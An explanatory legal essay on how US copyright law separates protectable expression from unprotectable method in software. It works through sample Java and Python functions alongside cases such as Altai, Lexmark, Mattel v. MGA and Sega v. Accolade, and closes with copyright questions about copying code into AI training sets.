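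Duan sides with the third group but criticizes its members for never saying what the expression is. That omission does no harm when a defendant has copied a whole program, because the copy must include the expression. It leaves a court with little guidance when the defendant has taken only a part, or only the design. Duan drew up his scheme as a critic with his own answer to offer, and some of the decisions fit more than one row. But the scheme does show why citing more cases rarely settles an argument about code, since the judges who decided them disagreed about whether to apply section 102(b) as written.

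The Supreme Court has had two chances to settle how courts should separate expression from function in code. It tied in *Lotus*, and in 2021 it decided *Google v. Oracle* on fair use alone, which left the question "in limbo", as Clifford and colleagues put it.

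## Which parts of a source file are free to copy?

Parties to a software case usually argue about parts of a file rather than the whole file. For many of these parts, the circuits would probably give the same answer despite their different theories. The Java file below is short enough to go through in full. A gardener with three thermometers in a greenhouse wants it to give a warning before the tomatoes freeze.

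```
 1  import java.util.Arrays;
 2
 3  /* Warns the gardener before the tomatoes freeze. */
 4  public class FrostWatch {
 5
 6      // Goldilocks rule: ignore the hottest and the coldest.
 7      public static double temperature(int[] readings) {
 8          int[] bowls = readings.clone();
 9          Arrays.sort(bowls);
10          int justRight = bowls[bowls.length / 2];
11          return toCelsius(justRight);
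12      }
13
14      public static String logLine(String date, int[] readings) {
15          double porridge = temperature(readings);
16          String alarm = "";
17          if (porridge < 2.0) alarm = "FROST";
18          return date + "," + porridge + "," + alarm;
19      }
20
21      // The sensor counts in sixteenths of a degree.
22      private static double toCelsius(int count) {
23          return count / 16.0;
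24      }
25  }
```

Another program calls `logLine` with a date and three readings, say 24, 23 and 400, the last from a broken thermometer. `logLine` calls `temperature`, which copies the list, sorts it and takes the middle number, 24. `toCelsius` divides that by 16 and gets 1.5 degrees. This is below 2, so `logLine` adds a warning and returns:

`2026-03-14,1.5,FROST`

### Parts that make the program work

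The **algorithm** is to sort the readings, take the middle one and convert it to degrees. Anyone may write a new file that takes the same steps, because section 102(b) excludes procedures and processes from copyright. The order of the steps is less clearly free to copy. The programmer could have converted all three readings to degrees before sorting them and got the same answer. In a court that followed *Whelan*, or the Federal Circuit's 2014 ruling on Java, she could argue that her order was expression because she had this choice.

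Duan would call the order a method too. He reads *Baker* to mean that a method of operation includes anything that affects a program's output, the order of its instructions or the contents of memory. Under this definition, even `(a + b) + c` and `a + (b + c)` are different methods, although they give the same sum. He admits that the definition is broad, but he has a good reason for choosing it, because whatever counts as expression under it will also count under a narrower one.

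Line 18 sets a **data format**: the date, the temperature and the alarm, separated by commas. If the gardener's phone reads the log and rings when the third item is `FROST`, it would not ring during a frost if a rival's program put the alarm first. The *Altai* court listed compatibility with other programs among the constraints that put an element outside copyright, so in the Second Circuit a rival could use the same format. Duan reaches the same conclusion without relying on compatibility. He compares a data structure, such as a patient record with slots for name, height and weight, to a blank form, which copyright does not protect under *Baker*. The Fifth Circuit was more generous to copyright owners in *Engineering Dynamics* (1994), but SAS Institute still lost its claim over formats under that court's law in 2023.

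The names `temperature` and `logLine` belong to the file's **API**, because other programs use them to call these routines. A routine's signature is its name together with the kinds of input it takes, here a list of whole numbers. Duan explains that the names still have a function after a compiler has translated the file, because a calling program finds each routine by looking up its name in a table in the compiled file. Renaming `logLine` to `writeEntry` makes the lookup fail, and the calling program stops with an error.

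Duan argues that a court should judge the two programs separately because they are separate works, so it doesn't matter that the author could change the name in both without breaking anything. This is persuasive for `logLine`, but it does not apply to `toCelsius`, because `private` in line 22 prevents other programs from calling that routine. Its name mainly informs people who read the file. Unlike Duan, the Federal Circuit would also protect the public names if their author had enough options when she chose them. A rival who copied them would then have to rely on fair use, as Google did.

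The word `readings` in line 7 names an input. A calling program in Java supplies the list without using that word, so changing it would not break the program. In Python, callers can write the names of inputs in their calls, so the same word could be part of the API.

The 16 in line 23 is there because the thermometer's maker designed it to count in sixteenths of a degree, and any other number would give the wrong temperature. Both *Altai* filters that could apply, merger and external constraints, exclude the 16 from copyright protection.

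Java's rules require most of lines 1 and 4, the **boilerplate** that programmers write before the main code. She could have avoided line 1 by writing `java.util.Arrays.sort` in full in line 9, but that still leaves only two options. She chose the name `FrostWatch`, which is rather obvious, but courts treat single names and short phrases as too minor for copyright.

Line 10 contains an **idiom**, a standard way of doing a small task. Most programmers would find the middle of a sorted list by dividing its length by two. They could write `(bowls.length - 1) / 2` instead and get the same answer for three thermometers, but there are few other ways to do it.

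### How courts apply merger

The 16 and the idiom are easy cases because hardly anyone would write them differently. For longer passages, a court has to decide how few alternatives there must be for the code to be free to copy. The Sixth Circuit answered this question for a very small program in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004). Lexmark made printers and put chips in some of its toner cartridges so that the printers would reject cartridges that other companies had refilled. The chips also held a program that estimated how much toner was left. One version was 37 bytes long and the other 55, less than a line of ordinary text. Static Control sold refillers a replacement chip with an exact copy of the program.

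The trial judge ordered Static Control to stop, partly because Lexmark could have written the program in other ways. The Sixth Circuit set the order aside, holding that a court must ask "whether other options practically exist under the circumstances", not just whether they exist in theory. The program did a simple job and had to fit in very little space. The printer also calculated a checksum from the program's bytes and refused to print if the result didn't match a number stored on the chip. A refiller who rewrote the program without knowing how the checksum worked would have had a cartridge the printer rejected. On the evidence so far, the court thought Lexmark was unlikely to prove that copyright covered the program.

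*Lexmark* helps people who copy code to make one product work with another. If a greenhouse controller accepted only files with the right checksum, a rival could use the same argument to copy the compiled version of FrostWatch byte for byte, including any names that survived in it. The decision gives much less help to someone who copies a long program without having to satisfy such a check, because a longer program has more practical alternatives.

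The most recent appeals decision to send back a merger ruling concerns a price list rather than code. Rapaport publishes a weekly list of diamond prices by size, colour and clarity. Nivoda runs an online diamond marketplace, which displays the percentage difference between its price for a stone and an international benchmark, according to the trial court's opinion on FindLaw. Rapaport sued, alleging that Nivoda had been copying the whole list since the summer of 2023.

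In May 2025 Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the claim with prejudice, so Rapaport could not bring it again (Robertson, 2025, *US judge applies merger doctrine, dismisses price list copyright dispute*). Rakoff reasoned that the idea was the market price of a particular kind of diamond, and that the only way to express it was the number on the list.

The Second Circuit revived the case on 4 September 2026. Stanford's *Rapaport v. Nivoda* (2026), a summary of the decision, gives its reasons. Rakoff had applied merger before either side had produced evidence, although it was not yet clear how Rapaport arrived at its prices or whether they could be expressed in only one way. If Rapaport's allegations are true, the list may record its expert opinion and not just facts about the market. The court sent the case back without deciding that copyright covers the prices. Rakoff must also consider Nivoda's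 other grounds for dismissal. He had not reached its arguments about copyright registration and fair use. (Later that month the Third Circuit upheld copyright in the headnotes of the legal database Westlaw, in a ruling whose treatment of merger Authors Alliance criticised in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).)

The outcome depends on how one describes the idea, as it did in *Apple v. Franklin*. A stone has one market price, but two experts may value it differently. This does not fully answer Rakoff's point, since Rapaport's own opinion that a stone is worth $9,000 can also be expressed only as $9,000. For software, this means a defendant in the Second Circuit who relies on merger will probably need evidence about how the programmer worked and what else she could have written, which will often require expert witnesses and lengthen the case.

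FrostWatch contains a number like Rapaport's. Water freezes at 0 degrees, but the 2.0 in line 17 reflects somebody's judgement about how much warning tomatoes need. Another gardener might have chosen 3.5. So merger may not exclude the number from protection, and in a program with thousands of such numbers an owner could cite *Rapaport* to keep the case going. But unlike a price in a list, which informs whoever reads it, the 2.0 also determines when the program writes `FROST`, and section 102(b) excludes methods however much judgement went into them. Copyright covers an element only if neither merger nor section 102(b) excludes it.

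### Conventions and house styles

FrostWatch also follows **conventions** that don't affect how the program runs. The class name starts with a capital letter and the routine names with a lowercase one. Each opening brace is at the end of a line, and the code inside it is indented by four spaces. Sun Microsystems recommended all of these in its *Java Code Conventions* of 1997.

A conventional choice can lose protection for either of two reasons. It may be functional, like the comma between the date and the temperature in the log, which the gardener's phone uses to find the temperature. Or it may simply have become standard, like the four-space indent. Nothing depends on using four spaces, and Google's Java guide prescribes two. But so many programmers indent by four that one who does so isn't copying anyone in particular, and scènes à faire covers habits of this kind.

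A functional choice is outside copyright even if only one program uses it, but a merely standard choice loses protection because of other people's habits, which can change after the author has written the file. Clifford and colleagues object to this second reason because it lets courts look back at a successful program and deny it protection on the ground that everyone liked and adopted its expression.

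The objection has some force, but only for people who start a standard. FrostWatch's author followed one that already existed, and under *Feist* she can't claim what did not originate with her. Duan has a different answer for people who do start one. He thinks that even the name of a local variable, which has no effect on the machine, can become unprotectable if programmers everywhere use it. For example, programmers conventionally use `i` for the variable that counts the steps of a loop, and readers would stumble over anything else. Duan jokingly calls such names "methods of operating a human", which turns the question of whether something is standard into a question of function. It also makes the boundary of protection vague, since most good names help readers.

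Companies often write their conventions down as a **house style**. Copyright covers the text of such a style guide but not the rules in it, just as it covered Selden's essay but not his bookkeeping. A rival may adopt every rule in Google's guide, and a coding model may write in Google's style. Copyright can still cover a particular file in that style, because the rules leave many choices to the programmer. Google requires the contents of a class to follow "some logical order, which its maintainer could explain if asked", but doesn't prescribe one. Two programmers who obeyed the whole guide would still write different comments, choose different names and group their routines differently. FrostWatch's author chose to call a list of thermometer readings `bowls`, which no guide required. In line 17, she also left out the braces that both guides require after an `if`.

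Duan treats style guides as evidence that formatting is personal, since companies would not need them if programmers had no habits of their own. That seems right about programmers in general, but the more strictly a company enforces its guide, the less its programmers choose, which weakens copyright claims over its files. Many teams now use a formatter, a program that automatically rewrites the spacing of every file. That spacing adds little or nothing to the copyright in a file.

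### Duan's communicative elements

Duan proposes looking for expression in what he calls the communicative elements of code. Such an element must not be a method of operation, meaning that it has no effect on the program's output, the order of its instructions or the contents of memory. Its author must also intend it to affect how people understand or experience the code. Duan lists six kinds, without claiming that the list is complete, and FrostWatch contains all six.

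**Comments** are the clearest case for protection, because the compiler discards them. Still, a court might well find nothing to protect in line 21, which states a fact about a thermometer in about as few words as possible. The case for line 6 is stronger, because its Goldilocks rule is a more individual way of explaining a median. Duan doesn't want to rest software copyright on comments alone, since software can easily strip them from a file and none of them reach the object code.

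**Whitespace** means spaces and line breaks. Java ignores nearly all of it. In Python, indentation determines which lines belong to a loop, so some of the spacing affects how the program runs. Duan's evidence that people use spacing expressively includes the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, a competition for programs that are hard to read. One 2019 winner, by Don Yang, encrypts files, and its code is laid out as a picture of an anime character.

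**Bound symbols** are names that have meaning only inside one routine, such as `bowls`, `justRight` and `porridge`. As with `wages` in the tax program, the choice of name doesn't affect how the program runs.

Programmers call alternative ways of writing the same instruction **syntactic sugar**. Duan's example comes from Perl, a language whose motto is "There's More Than One Way To Do It". To return a value when `$x` is not zero, a programmer can write `if ($x != 0) { return $y; }`, put the condition last with `return $y if $x != 0;`, or reverse the test with `return $y unless $x == 0;`. All three do the same thing but differ in emphasis, as differently worded English sentences can. In FrostWatch, the author left out optional braces around the instruction in line 17. This makes the code more compact, but braces would make it harder for a hasty colleague to introduce a mistake.

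Programmers care about such choices. In 1968 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published a letter attacking `goto`, an instruction that makes a program jump to another place in the code. He argued that readers could not easily work out how the program had got there. Others defended `goto` in print for almost twenty years. Much of the argument was about readability, since a compiler turns `goto` and its alternatives into similar jumps.

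**The order of variable declarations** is the fifth kind. A declaration makes a variable known to the compiler. FrostWatch declares `alarm` in line 16, just before it is needed, but the programmer could have declared it at the top of the routine.

The sixth is **the order of subroutines**. She put `toCelsius` last, although `temperature` depends on it, so that readers see the file's purpose before its details. Java accepts any order. The order can survive compilation, because the object code may keep it.

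Duan also names three things that inform readers but fail his test because they affect the machine. Routine names and data structures fail for the reasons that make `logLine` and the log format free. The third, the division of a program into subroutines, is a harder case. Steven Englund argued in a 1990 law review note that copyright should cover this division where there were several efficient ways of making it, reasoning that the processor carries out the same instructions however a programmer groups them. Duan replies that each call to a subroutine adds a few instructions, because the processor must jump to the routine and back.

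By this reasoning `toCelsius` is a method, because the author could have saved a call by writing `return justRight / 16.0;` in line 11. But software that runs Java programs often automatically merges a small routine into the one that calls it, so the processor may carry out the same instructions either way. Duan concedes a similar point about C, where programmers can define groups of instructions that the compiler copies into place. He accepts that a structure built from these may be purely communicative. Whether the division of a file into routines is expression would then depend on what a compiler does with it.

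He accepts this dependence. He notes that a newer version of Python may handle a compact way of building lists differently from the longer form it used to be equivalent to, and that the choice between them may no longer be purely expressive, because the improvement has made the difference useful. That makes sense as computer science but is awkward as law, because an author fixes her work when she saves the file, yet her copyright could shrink when somebody else later improved a compiler.

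Duan thinks that literal copying of source code would usually still infringe. He doesn't claim that copying a single space or name is enough to infringe. An owner would have to show that the defendant took enough of these elements in combination, and that they were not stock. For copying short of the whole text, he offers his list as an account of what remains protectable after *Altai*'s filtering.

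### Two rivals and three readings

Clifford and colleagues counted control statements in the students' programs and also measured creativity with the Creative Solution Diagnosis Scale, which psychologists designed for functional products. The students rated their own and one another's programs, and the expert rater was Adnan El-Nasan, one of the paper's four authors. The team concluded that programmers are about as creative as people in fields generally accepted as creative. From this they argue that almost anything more complicated than a program that prints "Hello, world!" deserves full copyright protection, that nontrivial software doesn't merge with its idea, and that the Supreme Court should have held Java's declarations copyrightable.

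The study does little to overcome section 102(b), because creativity did not make Selden's columns protectable either. Its counting scale also misses what is distinctive about FrostWatch. Any program that did the same job with one `if` and no loops would count as the same expression, even if it never mentioned Goldilocks or porridge. Clifford and colleagues left out variable names because including them would have made every program unique. They say in a footnote that choosing names is probably creative too, since Hemingway could have called his novel "The Bull Fight". They therefore agree with Duan about names like `porridge`, but disagree with him about almost all the code that makes the program run.

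Pamela Samuelson agrees with Duan about methods but disagrees about what copyright still protects. In a 2007 article, she read section 102(b) as excluding methods and systems themselves, however detailed, as well as the abstract ideas behind them. In a 1994 manifesto, she and three colleagues found unprotectable material at "virtually all levels of abstraction above the literal text". In 2016, Duan reports, she proposed that copyright should still prevent people from disguising a copied program with minor changes, such as new variable names or rearranged instructions.

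Suppose a rival, Ines, writes every line of her own greenhouse program. She keeps the names `temperature` and `logLine` and the log format so that the gardener's phone will work with it, and she uses the same method of sorting the temperatures and taking the middle one. Under Duan and Samuelson's reading, she may do this. Under Clifford and colleagues' reading, she has copied protected expression, at least in the names, and her best defence would be fair use. Ines seems to have the better case, since she has done what Baker did.

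Karl runs a copy of the original file through a tool that deletes the comments, changes `bowls` to `values` and `porridge` to `temp`, resets the spacing and moves `toCelsius` to the top. He sells the result, which runs exactly as before. Clifford and colleagues would say that he infringed. So would Samuelson, who wants copyright to prevent this kind of disguise. Under Duan's test, it is hard to see what protected material remains in the finished file. Making the initial complete copy may itself be an infringement, but it is a separate act from selling the cleaned version.

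This is the most serious difficulty for Duan, because few judges would want to rule for Karl. But Samuelson's answer has a problem too. If everything Karl kept is method, she has to explain what he took. She can say he took the author's particular lines of text, but *Baker* let people reproduce Selden's particular lines when they were using his system. A judge who wants to hold Karl liable therefore needs to find expression somewhere between the comments and the method, for instance in how the author divided the work and phrased each step. *Altai* left room for such expression, but Duan's strict reading of *Baker* rules it out.

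## How much copying does it take to infringe code?

After a court filters out the parts of a program that anyone may copy, it must decide how closely a rival's program has to match the rest to infringe. American courts require substantial similarity when a work has thick protection, which judges usually call broad, and a virtually identical copy when the protection is thin.

### The range of choices

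How much copying it takes to infringe depends on how many ways there are to express the idea. The clearest account of this comes from a lawsuit over dolls. Carter Bryant designed clothes and hair for collectors' Barbies at Mattel. In 2000, while still employed there, he took an idea for a line of trendy, big-headed fashion dolls to a rival, MGA. He had drawn sketches of the dolls and commissioned a preliminary sculpt, a bare plastic body without paint, hair or clothes. MGA turned the idea into the Bratz dolls, which were an immediate success. Mattel claimed that it owned the sketches and the sculpt, and a trial judge barred MGA from selling nearly every female Bratz doll.

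The Ninth Circuit set that order aside in *Mattel v. MGA Entertainment* (2010). Chief Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that copyright in a film about attacking aliens is broad because there are "gazillions" of ways to make one, while copyright in a painting of a red bouncy ball on a blank canvas is thin because there are only so many ways to paint it.

Mattel argued that the sculpt deserved broad protection because a designer can exaggerate the human figure in many ways. Kozinski agreed that someone could make a fashion doll with a large nose or a potbelly, but said such a doll would not express the idea behind Bratz, which called for somewhat idealised proportions. A designer could also enlarge the head or shrink the waist only so far before the doll looked freakish. So the sculpt had only thin protection. The sketches had broad protection because they also showed face paint, hairstyles, clothes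 and accessories, which designers can vary enormously. The trial judge still should not have counted the sketches' big heads and bratty look as similarities, because those were ideas.

In a footnote, Kozinski explained why the two standards often lead to the same result. Suppose a doll has 20 features, and 18 of them follow from the idea. A court can ignore the 18 and ask whether the rival's versions of the other two are substantially similar. Or it can compare the dolls as a whole and require a near-perfect match. Since the dolls will share the 18 features, the result of the second test also depends on the other two.

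### Works made of free parts

Sometimes every part of a work is free to copy, and the author's only contribution is choosing and arranging the parts. *Feist* allows copyright in that selection and arrangement if it is original. The issue in a case about glass jellyfish was how original it has to be.

Richard Satava made sculptures of brightly coloured jellyfish inside clear glass. Christopher Lowry made sculptures so similar that many people confused the two, and he admitted that he had examined one of Satava's. In *Satava v. Lowry*, Judge Ronald Gould (2003) considered the features one at a time and concluded that anyone could copy each of them. Real jellyfish have tentacles and rounded bells, many are brightly coloured, and they swim vertically. Tapering clear glass was standard in this centuries-old art.

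Gould then held that a combination of free parts has copyright only if the parts are "numerous enough" and their selection and arrangement "original enough" to make an original work. A tune may have copyright, for instance, even though the notes of the scale are free. Satava's combination was too ordinary to qualify, and the court had photographs of dozens of other glass jellyfish that looked much the same. Satava could still claim the curls of particular tendrils, the arrangement of certain colours and the unusual shapes of some bells, but only against virtually identical copies.

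Protection for a selection and arrangement is usually thin because its owner doesn't own the parts. If a loose resemblance were enough to infringe, the owner would in effect control the parts too, since most of the resemblance would come from them. The US government took a similar view of music in its brief in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin*, a case about the opening of "Stairway to Heaven". It argued that the passage the band had allegedly copied used standard musical elements and had at most a thin copyright.

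In *Skidmore v. Zeppelin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit abandoned its "inverse ratio" rule, under which a plaintiff needed to show less similarity if the defendant had more access to the work. AI developers usually have complete access to the files they train on. Copyright owners who sue in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, can no longer argue that this access lowers the similarity they must prove.

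Virtual identity became a standard for software in Apple's lawsuit against Microsoft over the look of Windows. In 1985 Apple licensed Microsoft to use the visual displays in Windows 1.0, many of which resembled those of Apple's Lisa and Macintosh computers. Later versions looked more like the Macintosh, partly because their windows could overlap, and Apple sued. It also sued Hewlett-Packard over NewWave, a program that worked with Windows. Apple wanted the court to decide whether the products were substantially similar in their "total concept and feel."

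Judge Pamela Rymer (1994), in *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp*, approved the trial court's method of breaking the screens into parts before comparing them. Apple's licence covered more than 90% of the disputed features in Windows and two thirds of those in NewWave. Most of the rest followed from the idea of a screen that works like a desktop. Programmers could show several windows at once only by tiling or overlapping them, and a picture of a page was an obvious icon for a document. Only a few small features of NewWave copied anything Apple could protect, among them a dimmed folder icon and a trash can. Apple could still claim its arrangement of the whole screen, but only against a virtually identical one. It lost because it chose not to argue that Windows met that standard.

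Apple v. Microsoft offers only limited support for the view that copyright in code is thin, because the licence accounted for most of the result and Apple sued over what appeared on the screen, not over Microsoft's code. But Judge Rymer said that an interface is partly a tool and that limited computing power narrowed its designers' choices, and both points also apply to code.

### Is copyright in code thin or thick?

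Those who think copyright protection for code is thin argue that anyone may use a program's method, that the need for speed rules out many designs, and that standards and other programs determine many of the names and formats. In *Google v. Oracle*, Justice Stephen Breyer repeated a remark from *Feist* that protection is thin where copyrightable material is bound up with uncopyrightable material. Duan quotes several scholars who take this view of software. Dennis Karjala proposed in 1987 that only "slavish verbatim and near verbatim copying" should infringe. In 2019 Pamela Samuelson wrote that thin protection may be the surest way to stop copyright from giving programmers patent-like control.

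The argument for thick protection is that small choices multiply. A programmer who makes 20 independent decisions, with three sensible options each time, could write about 3.5 billion different programs. Arthur Miller, who had served on CONTU, argued in 1993 that programmers working separately would not produce the same structural details, let alone the same instructions. He had been more doubtful in 1967, when he saw difficulties in protecting a program against anything beyond duplication of its instructions. In a 1994 student note, Jon Wilkins compared a program to a compilation because the programmer selects algorithms, arranges the flow of data and coordinates the parts.

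The multiplication argument is good evidence on whether somebody copied, because two long programs will hardly ever match by accident. It is weaker evidence of thick protection, because protection under *Mattel* depends on how many ways there are to express the same idea, and many of the 20 decisions may be about the method instead. If 15 of them change what the computer does, Duan's reading of section 102(b) leaves five, which allow 243 combinations. A court that followed the Federal Circuit's 2014 ruling on Java could count all 20. So whether protection is thin or thick depends largely on how a court reads section 102(b). Size still helps an owner, because even if most of a million-line program is method, it will contain thousands of comments and names that its programmers chose freely. Someone who copies those in bulk has taken a good deal of expression.

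Courts have applied both the virtual identity and substantial similarity standards. In *Yield Dynamics v. TEA Systems* (2007), as Duan reports, a federal trial court in California observed that the defendants had copied the order of the code, its comments and variable names, and even its spacing and capitalisation, but still required evidence that the two works were virtually identical. In *Altai*, the Second Circuit instead looked for substantial similarity in what remained after filtration.

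The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida and its neighbours, used both standards in one case. Emilio Sotolongo had written ACES, a program for laying out wooden roof trusses. MiTek bought his employer, largely to get the software. He then went to a competitor, ArcE, and wrote a similar program called TrussPro, and MiTek sued. It admitted that the two programs' code was not substantially similar, and based its claim on the menus and screens.

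In *MiTek Holdings v. Arce Engineering Company*, Judge Stanley Birch (1996) held that a screen layout claimed as a compilation is infringed only by a virtually identical one. TrussPro's layout was not virtually identical to that of ACES, partly because it showed commands as icons where ACES used words. Birch applied the looser test of substantial similarity to individual elements that had survived filtration, an approach that matches Kozinski's footnote. A court's choice of standard may therefore matter less than how much it filters out. These decisions differ most from the Third Circuit's in *Whelan*, where the judges looked for substantial similarity and treated most of the program's structure as expression.

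### Four copies of one function

The Python function below divides a restaurant bill. It is 40 lines long, including the blank ones.

```
 1  def split_bill(orders, tip_percent):
 2      """Work out what each diner owes, in whole cents.
 3
 4      orders lists (diner, dish, price) for everything served.
 5      The whole party shares whatever "table" ordered.
 6      """
 7      # Who came to dinner?
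 8      diners = []
 9      for diner, dish, price in orders:
10          if diner != "table" and diner not in diners:
11              diners.append(diner)
12      if not diners:
13          return {}
14
15      # Everyone pays for their own plate.
16      plates = {}
17      for diner in diners:
18          plates[diner] = 0
19      platter = 0
20      for diner, dish, price in orders:
21          if diner == "table":
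22              platter += price
23          else:
24              plates[diner] += price
25
26      # The tip follows the appetite. Round every share down.
27      bill = (sum(plates.values()) + platter) * (100 + tip_percent) // 100
28      heads = len(diners)
29      owed = {}
30      for diner in diners:
31          portion = plates[diner] * heads + platter
32          owed[diner] = portion * (100 + tip_percent) // (100 * heads)
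33
34      # The hungriest diners pick up the crumbs.
35      crumbs = bill - sum(owed.values())
36      greedy = sorted(diners, key=plates.get, reverse=True)
37      for diner in greedy[:crumbs]:
38          owed[diner] += 1
39
40      return owed
```

Suppose Ann has soup for $5, Bob a steak for $15 and Cal a salad for $7. They share $4 of bread and tip 10%, so the bill is $34.10. Rounding each share down leaves two cents unpaid, so the function adds one cent each to Bob's and Cal's shares, because their orders cost the most. Ann owes $6.96, Bob $17.97 and Cal $9.17.

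The rule for the spare cents is a method, as are the sums. What the author can most safely claim is the wording of the comments and her choice of names such as `platter`, `crumbs` and `greedy`. Suppose she published the function on its own, and four people copied it without permission in different ways. Leaving fair use aside, these are the likely results:

| Copy | If only virtual identity infringes | If substantial similarity is enough |
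|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Infringes | Infringes |
| Same text with new variable names | Probably infringes | Infringes |
| New code for the same algorithm | Does not infringe | Probably does not infringe |
| Line-by-line translation into JavaScript | Uncertain | Probably infringes |

The **verbatim copy** infringes because it includes all of the function's expression, so a court needn't identify exactly which parts are expression. The copier's best defence would be that the function contains no expression. That might work for one line, but is unlikely to for 40 lines with comments like these.

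In the **renamed copy**, lines 37 and 38 might read:

```
for person in ranked[:remainder]:
    totals[person] += 1
```

The comments, order and layout are unchanged, so the copy would almost certainly be substantially similar. It would probably also be virtually identical, because software can change names automatically and the copier added nothing else. But the names were some of the author's most personal choices, and without them her claim depends more on the comments. If the copier also deleted the comments, as Karl did with FrostWatch, a court that requires virtual identity might find that little more than the method remained.

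For the **new code**, a programmer reads the function, works out what it does and writes her own:

```
from collections import Counter

def shares(items, tip):
    own, common = Counter(), 0
    for name, _, cents in items:
        if name == "table":
            common += cents
        else:
            own[name] += cents
    n, rate = len(own), 100 + tip
    due = {p: (own[p] * n + common) * rate // (100 * n) for p in own}
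    short = (sum(own.values()) + common) * rate // 100 - sum(due.values())
    for p, _ in own.most_common(short):
        due[p] += 1
    return due
```

This charges Ann, Bob and Cal the same amounts. Nearly everything the two versions share is the method, which section 102(b) allows her to use. Her main risk is a court that still reasons as the Third Circuit did in *Whelan*. Splitting a bill doesn't require charging the spare cents to the hungriest diners, so such a court might treat that rule as expression.

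The **translation** is the hardest case. Almost every line of code looks different in JavaScript, but the translator has kept the comments, the names and the order:

```
// The hungriest diners pick up the crumbs.
for (const diner of greedy.slice(0, crumbs)) {
    owed[diner] += 1;
}
```

A court that looked for substantial similarity would probably find infringement, because the Copyright Act gives authors control over translations of their work and the comments are copied word for word. Under the virtual identity standard, the translator could point out that the code doesn't match. The author could reply that the differences come from the rules of JavaScript and that the translator made hardly any choices of his own. She seems to have the better argument as long as her comments and names survive. Without them, the translation is much closer to the new code, because most of what it shares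 with the original is the method.

### Trivial copying and the owner's list

Copying that is too slight to infringe is called de minimis. Courts compare the amount copied with the owner's whole work. If `split_bill` were part of a restaurant system with 20,000 lines, it would be 0.2% of the program, and copying it might not infringe. In the dispute over roof trusses, the trial judge found five protectable elements in ACES, four of them substantially similar to parts of TrussPro. MiTek still lost because it hadn't shown that these elements were significant in the program as a whole.

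Birch accepted that copying even a small amount can infringe if it is important enough. The owner of `split_bill` could not show this by arguing that customers buy the system because it divides bills fairly, since that describes the method, which the court has already filtered out. She would have to show that the comments and names, which customers never see, matter to the program.

Owners also have to tell the court which parts they claim as original. MiTek gave the trial judge a list of 18 features, then complained on appeal that he had not broken them down further. Birch answered that MiTek had the burden of proof, and added that in any software case, including one about copied code, it may be best to make the owner say at the start which elements it considers protectable. Apple had objected to supplying a list, but Rymer held that the judge was entitled to ask for one. Without this step,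 a jury may decide that two programs are similar simply because they do the same job.

The 2023 ruling against SAS Institute rested on the same duty. IPWatchdog's *Newman Dissents from CAFC View that SAS Failed to Show Copyrightability* (2023) quotes the majority's view that SAS had to identify "with specificity" the elements it said World Programming had copied. Apple and MiTek had faced the same demand for a list in the 1990s, though Judge Newman called the 2023 ruling a "far-reaching change".

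For `split_bill`, the author should not list "a fair way of handling the last few cents", because that is a method, and copyright doesn't protect methods. She could safely list the comment about the hungriest diners and the crumbs, but she would then have to persuade the court that it matters to a 20,000-line restaurant system.

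## Is copying whole programs into a training set infringement?

Each person who copied `split_bill` ended up with a finished function that a court could compare with the original. A company that trains a coding model may never publish a line of the function, but it copies all 40 lines before training begins. Under American law, that copying is infringement unless an exception excuses it, and section 102(b) does not excuse it.

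### Four places to look for a copy

Suppose the author has put `split_bill` on GitHub, and a company downloads it along with millions of other files. Saving the file makes a copy. The company's engineers then discard duplicates, convert the rest into tokens and save those too. The tokens are numbers, but software can turn them back into the author's text, comments included. Saving them therefore also makes a copy under the Copyright Act, which counts an object as a copy if people can perceive or reproduce the work from it "with the aid of a machine or device".

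During training, computers load batches of these tokens into memory. A work must remain there for more than a transitory time to count as fixed, so the company could argue that a batch passing through a chip in a fraction of a second is not a copy. Winning that argument would not help much as long as the dataset is still saved on the company's disks.

Training produces the model's weights, which are its adjustable numbers. Whether the weights contain copies of the training files is disputed. The model may also reproduce a file in its output.

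*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports more than a hundred pending American lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright, most of them over training. The defendants in the training cases concede that their datasets contain copies but argue that the copying was fair use, and judges have decided the first of these cases on that question.

Section 102(b) would be a simpler defence, but it leaves owners with a claim over any file that contains protected expression. Even if the company wanted only the methods, which copyright doesn't protect, it copied the expression too. Someone who photocopies the whole of Selden's book to learn his bookkeeping also copies his essay, which *Baker* left under copyright. In the same way, a company that saves `split_bill` saves the comment about the hungriest diners along with the rule for the spare cents.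 Section 102(b) does defeat claims over files with no protected expression, such as a one-line test for even numbers, and a large dataset will hold many of those.

### Sega v. Accolade

The Ninth Circuit considered a similar defence in 1992, in a case about video games. Sega made the Genesis console and licensed other companies to write games for it. Accolade, a games publisher, looked into a licence but gave up because Sega wanted to manufacture all of Accolade's games. Accolade then set out to learn for itself what a game needed to run on the console.

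Judge Stephen Reinhardt's opinion for the Ninth Circuit in *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc* (1992) describes how Accolade learned to make games for Sega's Genesis console. Accolade bought a Genesis and three Sega game cartridges. Its engineers wired a decompiler into the console to translate the games' object code back into a kind of source code, then printed the results. They marked up the printouts to find what the three games had in common, loaded the code back into a computer, and changed it to see what happened. They recorded their findings in a manual that, by their account, described the console's requirements and contained none of Sega's code. Accolade wrote its Genesis games from the manual.

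A later version of the console refused to run these games. It checked each cartridge for the letters S-E-G-A in a short piece of code. Accolade's engineers had noticed this code in every Sega game but had not worked out what it was for. Accolade added 20 to 25 bytes containing the code to its own games, which were between 500,000 and 1.5 million bytes long. Accolade said it had copied nothing else from Sega into its products.

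Accolade argued that copying a program while developing a product doesn't infringe unless the product resembles the original. The court held that this "intermediate copying" can infringe whatever the product looks like, because the Copyright Act gives owners the right to reproduce their work and makes no exception for copies used only internally. Accolade also argued that section 102(b) allowed it to disassemble Sega's code to reach the ideas inside. The court answered that a general right to do this would undo the settled rule that copyright covers object code. It also rejected Accolade's section 117 defense, because that section allows the copying needed to run a program, and Accolade had made printouts to study. An AI company would have the same problem with section 117, because it trains on programs without running them.

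Accolade won on fair use. In the full opinion, which Digital Law Online reproduces, the court relied mostly on the form in which companies sell software. A reader can take the accounting system from a textbook without copying the author's sentences, but nobody could do the same with Sega's cartridges. Even an engineer who translated the object code by hand would have to write it down, and writing it down is copying. If the law forbade this copying, Sega could use its copyright in the surrounding code to control the console's requirements, which it had never patented.

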